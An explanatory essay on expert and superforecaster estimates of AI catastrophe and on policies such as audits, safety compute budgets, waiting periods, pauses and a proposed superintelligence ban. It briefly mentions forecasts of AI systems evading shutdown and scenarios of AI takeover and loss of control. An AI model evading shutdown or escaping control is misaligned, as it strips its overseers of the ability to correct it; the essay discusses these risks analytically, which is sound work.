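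The forecasts also varied with the time people spent on them. The concerned group's median for the testers' finding was 40% in a ten-minute version of the question and 25% in the hour-long version, while the sceptics gave 1% in both. The gap between the groups was therefore much larger in the short version, though the wording also differed slightly.

### Broader harms and a thousand years

The camps came much closer when the organisers added harms less extreme than extinction and extended the deadline to the year 3023. Three of the six outcomes on the broader list were forms of extinction: through deliberate misuse of AI, through an AI system's own intentions, or by accident. The others were the loss of half the world's population and two routes to widespread misery, in which the median person's well-being falls below 4 out of 10.

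| What AI causes | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 |
| Death of more than 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
| Any of the six harms by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Any of the six harms by 3023 | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

Adding milder harms sharply reduced the ratio but increased the gap in percentage points. Extending the deadline reduced both. The ratio also falls if we compare odds, which have no upper limit, from about 200 in the first row to 1.6 in the last, so the smaller ratios aren't just a result of larger probabilities approaching 100%.

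But the two groups were mostly thinking of different harms. The sceptics' medians for the six outcomes by 2100 add up to 7.6%, with misery accounting for 6.5 points and extinction for less than 0.1. The concerned group's medians add up to 23.5%, with extinction accounting for 15.5 points. That total is below 35% because the medians of separate answers needn't add up to the median for the whole list. A sceptic worried about a surveillance state and a researcher worried about extinction could both say "30%" and still disagree about which research to fund.

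The two groups also expected the harm at different times. The concerned group put the chance of one of the six harms at 35% before 2100, 3% in the following century and 1% between 2200 and 3023. The sceptics gave 7.6%, 12% and 20% for the same periods. Both groups thought AI was about 90% likely to surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that society might decide not to use powerful AI widely.

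The timing of a harm affects how much a funder would spend now to prevent it. A funder who weights each year at 99% of the one before, as Jones's economic model does, would give a harm in 2450 only about 1.4% of the weight of the same harm in 2023. Even a funder who weights all generations equally might doubt that today's research would prevent a harm in 2450. People who agree about the risk over the next thousand years could therefore still favor very different spending this decade.

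### Fifty deaths, or a tenth of humanity

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has produced forecasts from a much larger group since June 2025. *Introducing LEAP* describes more than 300 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. They answer new questions about once a month.

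In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median forecasts of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters thought such an event slightly more likely than experts did, a reversal of the usual order. Both groups most often imagined cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. The public's median was well below both, and in the panel's first surveys the public had mostly expected slower AI progress than the experts did.

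In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by 2050 was about seven times the superforecasters'. On the panel's smaller disaster, the groups nearly agree. The panel has different members and answered almost four years later, so we can't attribute the whole change to the milder event. The smaller disaster also covers a very wide range of events. Both 50 deaths and a $100 billion loss would count, but at $10 million a life, 50 deaths are a loss of $500 million, 200 times less. Two people who both say 65% might be thinking of a train crash and a national blackout, and want to spend very different sums to prevent them.

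Experts and superforecasters also agreed on a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. This is a forecast of what governments will do, so people can give the same answer whether they would welcome the restriction or oppose it.

Similar medians can hide wide disagreement between individuals. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The experts' professions explained little of the disagreement. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between professions showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than the 20 or so expected by chance.

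Individual experts disagreed widely about whether AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower. Events can settle a concrete disagreement like this, but the answer may do little to resolve the argument about risk. In the 2023 project, the median sceptic would have put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030, and at 0.10% if it didn't.

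The Forecasting Research Institute has also studied whether AI could increase biological risk, a more specific danger than AI catastrophe in general. It recruited superforecasters and 46 experts, 27 of whom had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The experts expected near-future language models to raise the risk. To guide a budget, such a study also needs forecasts of how much particular safeguards would lower the risk, because those forecasts measure tractability.

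### How fast AI improves

People may disagree about risk because they imagine different futures, so the panel's 2026 survey specified two. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years.

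| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute's summary gives these medians only for experts, so we can't use them to tell whether specifying the future narrows the gap between experts and superforecasters. Different expectations about the speed of progress can still produce a large disagreement, since the fivefold difference for 2100 is nearly as large as the gap between AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament.

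Earlier evidence suggests that differing views on how fast AI will advance don't explain most of the gap between those groups. When the tournament's participants assumed that transformative AI would arrive by 2070, the experts' median probability of extinction was still about six times the superforecasters'. The two camps in the 2023 project were also far apart on the risk, even though they agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century.

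Disagreement about how fast AI will improve should affect how people divide a fixed budget, unlike disagreement about how dangerous the world is in general. The median expert attributed about 67% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Suppose two advisers accept both figures, divide $100 million in proportion to risk, and disagree only about how fast AI will improve. The one who expects rapid progress would spend about $67 million on AI risk, and the one who expects slow progress would spend about $30 million.

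### A vote share mistaken for a probability

The experts predicted what percentage of panel members would say, in December 2030, that each scenario was the closest match to reality. The average prediction was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The institute at first reported these figures as the chance of each scenario happening by 2030, but they don't measure how likely the experts think rapid progress is, which would be useful to know.

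A critic explained the difference with an election. If Joe Biden is expected to win 55% of the vote, his chance of winning could be 90%. Similarly, suppose one expert sees a 23% chance that AI progress will be so rapid that everyone on the panel calls it rapid, and expects that otherwise nobody will. Another is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects an overenthusiastic 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Both would answer 23%, although the second sees no chance of rapid progress.

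After the criticism, the institute corrected its wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The original wording had also left out that the scenario only needed to be the best match among the options, so AI wouldn't have to do everything in the description.

The 23% is a predicted share of votes, not a probability, so it can't be used to calculate an overall risk. Multiplying it by the experts' 10% risk under rapid progress would wrongly suggest that this scenario adds 2.3 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. Questions about other people's answers can also make groups seem to agree more than they do, since an optimist and a pessimist who know the panel equally well should predict the same vote.

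### Agreement with and without money

Disagreements about AI risk can therefore look smaller even when the question doesn't mention a budget. Experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts for a disaster with a low threshold, and the two camps of 2023 nearly agreed about serious harm over a thousand years. But making a question concrete wasn't enough by itself, since the camps' forecasts for extreme economic growth and for AI that evades shutdown each differed by a factor of more than twenty.

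These questions also narrow disagreement, but differently from a fixed budget, which hides disagreement about the overall level of danger. A broader list of harms includes outcomes that sceptics already take seriously, and a longer deadline removes much of the disagreement about timing. The dispute about extinction this century remains after all of these changes.

The disagreement may still matter less for some decisions than the probabilities suggest. One sceptic in the 2023 project argued that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity will die as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. That is reasonable only for measures cheap enough to be worth taking at 1%.

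## Policies that rival camps both accept, and the costs at which they part

A measure cheap enough to be worth taking at a 1% risk should also appeal to people who think the risk is far higher. Some well-known opponents have listed measures they would both support, most fully in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, November 2025). Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, wrote the essay "AI as Normal Technology". Three of their co-authors on *Common Ground*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, helped write "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people.

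### Two forecasts, one list

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expected AI to transform the world within about ten years. They gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively, for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Kapoor and Narayanan expected gradual change, as with electricity or the internet, and thought people would keep outperforming the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

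The group put no price on its shared recommendations, but most have a recognisable kind of cost.

| Shared recommendation | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Invest in research on aligning AI with people's values | Money |
| Build technical expertise in government | Public money |
| Require developers to disclose safety measures, and have independent auditors test systems during and after training | Some money, and time if training has to wait for the results |
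| Protect whistleblowers and outside safety researchers | Little |
| Keep current AI from controlling critical systems, such as nuclear weapons | Slower adoption in those areas |
| Watch for rapid AI progress in secret | Money for monitoring, and less commercial secrecy |
| Help useful AI spread through the economy | None in speed, since this favours faster adoption |

Nothing on the list requires a developer to slow its research. The recommendation to invest in alignment doesn't specify an amount, a weakness it shares with any question about priorities, so $10 million and $10 billion would both satisfy it. The two camps might also spend the money differently. Kapoor and Narayanan rely more on ways of controlling AI other than alignment, which "AI 2027" predicts will fail once AI becomes much more capable than people.

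Everyone in the group thought a secret burst of rapid AI progress would be dangerous, but they didn't address the harder question of whether governments should stop a company that automated AI research openly.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six claims in Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Two of the other claims bear directly on budgets: that policymakers can give "speculative" risks a low priority, and that they shouldn't prepare for risks that are not immediate enough. The camps would find it hard to avoid either dispute if they had to divide a budget together. Kapoor and Narayanan have also discussed in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views.

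The common ground is more convincing because some of the group had first spent two days, at a workshop in July 2025, trying and failing to find strong disagreements about the next few years. But at least one shared forecast didn't last. In November 2025 everyone in the group thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that AI would surpass every human expert before then. The agreement about policy has lasted better, at least on Kokotajlo's side, where Lifland still backs compulsory audits.

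### Audits, compulsory and voluntary

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, disagrees with Lifland about whether to pause AI development, but both support closer scrutiny of new models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed laws that would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Lifland (2026) supported all three requirements in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

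The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026, also commits the companies to audits, along with internal controls and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Days earlier, the Associated Press had reported that Trump was resisting calls for greater government oversight.

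A compulsory audit needn't cost a company much more than an equally thorough voluntary one. If Trump accepts voluntary audits but resists compulsory ones, expense is unlikely to be the reason. Some disagreements about cheap measures are therefore about who gets to make companies comply.

### What a third of the research budget would mean

Proposals for a fixed safety budget are more demanding. In a 2024 article in *Science*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. In July 2023, OpenAI promised its alignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years, but it disbanded the team less than a year later.

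Anthropic has since disclosed that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The table shows two ways the company could increase that share.

| Safety's share of research computing | Extra research computing needed, if nothing is cut | Cut to other research, if the total stays the same |
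|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 20% |
| One third | 41% | 29% |

A company with enough money could therefore reach a third without slowing its other research. A company that couldn't buy more chips would have to slow that research or take computing power from customers. Gan models this choice and finds that which option is cheaper depends on how much customers would gain from getting the finished AI sooner.

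The 6% is a share of computing power in one week at one company, so it isn't directly comparable with a third of a budget, which also pays for staff. Safety researchers may use less computing power per person than people who train large models, in which case safety's share of spending would be higher than 6%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains that the company published such figures because the public can't see inside AI developers. For the same reason, comparing safety and development spending in dollars across the industry would involve a lot of guesswork.

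The best recent figure for OpenAI comes from *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), which reports that the company's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, or a sixth of the new total. This money pays for watching AI systems, not for research on how to make them safer, so it would be a mistake to add the figure to Anthropic's 6% or to rank the companies by these two numbers.

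The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) calls for a firmer commitment, a quarter of computing power for safety, partly because safety often accounts for 20–30% of a nuclear plant's capital costs. The deadline is when AI reaches 205 on the ECI, a capability index on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The post acknowledges that other plans demand far more, but presents a quarter as something that could actually happen.

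In the United States, Jones's suggested minimum of 1% of GDP would cost taxpayers or companies about $310 billion a year, but it wouldn't necessarily delay AI. Someone who thinks AI is harmless could therefore object to Jones's proposal more than to a short delay, while an AI company might much prefer public spending to a delay of its own products.

### Delays of two weeks, and of many years

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly, in addition to doing more safety work, so that work on the risks can keep up. Two months later Amodei suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly better model to improve the next one. Anthropic would start with 14 days, as an experiment. It had also delayed a training run, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay,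 calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Lifland and his colleagues estimated that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every improved model, beginning in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day waiting period would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Postponing one training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are medians from a model with very uncertain inputs, and Lifland thinks the estimate for the postponed training run is slightly too low.

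Lifland welcomed the waiting periods but thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

A pause moves resources as well as stopping work. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defends a version in which one company stops research on more capable AI, moves its staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if other companies don't follow. That would cost the company much less than stopping for good. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of a slowdown in which a company cuts research on new capabilities from 66% of its computing power to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. Capabilities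 research falls by about 70%, more than twice the reduction that a one-third safety share would make in Anthropic's other research.

A ban would cut spending on one kind of AI to zero. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently outlaw AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

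The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, but it has supporters inside AI companies who describe the risk differently. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said only that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly. People who assign quite different probabilities to catastrophe can evidently support even a very costly policy.

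### Whether agreement falls as the cost rises

The table sets out the main proposals, roughly in order of how much they would delay AI.

| Proposal | Cost | Supporters | Objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits and disclosure | Some money, little delay | Both camps in the joint statement; Amodei; six companies in a voluntary form | Trump has resisted greater government oversight |
| 1% of GDP | About $310 billion a year in the United States | Jones | Other uses of the money |
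| A third of AI research budgets | More money, or less research on capabilities | Bengio and co-authors | Companies would have to give up money or speed |
| Waiting periods | Weeks to months | Amodei; Lifland, as a first step | Critics call 14 days far too short |
| A pause | Possibly years | Lifland | Amodei calls it infeasible and undesirable |
| A permanent ban on superintelligence | Everything superintelligence might offer | Sanders and Casar; some company staff | Congress is unlikely to pass it |

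Amodei and Lifland fit the claim well, since they agree about audits and short delays but disagree about a pause. A debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted in November 2026 is more surprising, because the two guests' forecasts were closer than those of the people who wrote the joint statement. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of an "intelligence explosion" that would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. In his introduction to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Patel writes that they agreed on far more than he had expected, including that society needs a workable plan.

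But Erdil thought it was too early to pause, while Kokotajlo thought people would probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless companies slowed down substantially. Kapoor and Kokotajlo, whose forecasts for strong AGI were decades apart, had jointly supported a list of policies. In these two cases, at least, agreement depended more on how much a policy required than on how close the forecasts were.

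This comparison is limited. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether future AI systems would treat people well, so their estimates of catastrophe may differ more than their forecasts of an intelligence explosion. The joint statement also listed only points of agreement, so it could hardly have shown disagreement about a cheap measure. AI researchers in the 2023 survey did answer both kinds of question. A majority favored more safety research, but they split almost evenly over the speed of progress.

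In theory, rival camps should agree less as a policy's drawbacks grow, then agree again once the drawbacks are large enough that both reject it. Suppose Ruth and Daniel both expect a slowdown to remove a tenth of AI risk, and both consider a year's delay as bad as an extra 0.1 percentage points of risk. Ruth puts the risk at 3%, so she would accept up to three years of delay to remove 0.3 points. Daniel puts it at 0.3%, so he would accept less than four months to remove 0.03 points. They would both support a two-month delay, disagree about a one-year delay, and both reject a five-year one.

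### Values, trust, China and speed

A pause differs from an audit in more ways than cost. Even two people with the same estimate of the risk can value what a pause would give up differently:

cost of a pause = years of delay × cost of each year + chance of never restarting × value of what would be lost

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and predicts that a pause would end the investment boom and make progress hard to restart. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, says she thinks the chance of never restarting is low and that too much regulation would do far less harm than too little. At Ruth's 3% estimate, her slowdown would remove only 0.3 percentage points of risk, so she would reject it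 if she thought it had a 1% chance of becoming permanent and considered that as bad as extinction.

Distrust of government could divide people in the same way. At a conference panel, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training the most advanced AI. According to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026), the entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". Hodak's objection would apply even if a ban required no spending and did not slow progress. Lifland also sees huge problems with letting officials block AI systems, but he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own products.

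Competition with China leads people to opposite conclusions. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks America's lead is too short for the slowdown he wants, and concludes that it needs a deal with China. In Patel's (2026) interview *Paul Christiano*, the head of the Alignment Research Center argues that companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their secrets, because otherwise China could steal a superintelligence as it emerges. Pollsters could measure how much competition with China matters by asking about the same pause with and without Chinese participation. An objection based only on China should disappear when China joins, but Amodei also cites AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely.

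If cost alone explained the disagreement, everyone who accepted a pause should also accept cheaper safety research. But someone who believed that safety research speeds up AI might support the pause and refuse to fund the research. Amodei acknowledges part of this problem, writing that a leading company can improve safety practices across the industry but also accelerates the field. According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel raised the reverse worry about a pause, asking Sanders "Pause to do what?" and arguing that stopping could make an AI takeover more likely. If he is right, people who fear a takeover should oppose a pause even if it costs nothing.

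Even people who want AI development to stop disagree with one another. The writer Scott Alexander supports a global pause but objects to campaigners who focus on getting companies to stop on their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, defends those campaigners, though he thinks the practical differences are smaller than they look. Their disagreement is mainly about tactics, so better estimates of the risk probably wouldn't settle it.

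### Progress or postponement

Low-cost policies that both camps accept let governments act while the larger argument continues, and some may help resolve it. Auditors could find out whether AI systems are becoming harder to control. The two camps are also working together on measurements that would show whose forecast is coming true. Records of how companies use computing power would be useful now, and any enforceable slowdown would need them. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep the error in such records to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. Lifland likewise sees the 14-day waiting period partly as practice.

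Others see evasion. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The statistician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He had first likened Amodei's plan to slowing to 50, but changed the figure to 85 after reading about the 14 days. Even if the most dangerous stage took six more generations of models, as Häggström supposes, the waiting periods would total only 12 weeks.

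Agreement on a low-cost policy is harder to dismiss as evasion if the policy specifies what will happen if the findings are bad. The joint statement calls for audits but doesn't say what a government should do when a system fails one. Amodei would let the government block dangerous systems, and Lifland agrees. The proposal to give safety a quarter of computing power is similarly conditional, since the larger commitment takes effect only if AI reaches a stated level of capability.

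Rival camps can agree on commitments like these because their forecasts differ. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their view of AI as a normal technology would fail if strong AGI arrived within the next decade. If they think it won't arrive that soon, they should give up little by promising to pause when it does. "AI 2027" forecasts a much earlier arrival, and on its timeline the same promise would be a serious restraint.

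The difficulty is choosing a trigger that both sides would recognise in time. Lifland thinks governments can't avoid contested judgments about which systems to block, because no one can assess the risks well, and Irving doubts that companies will act on ambiguous evidence. A trigger that requires unmistakable proof of strong AGI might satisfy Kapoor and Narayanan, but Kokotajlo would expect it to come too late.
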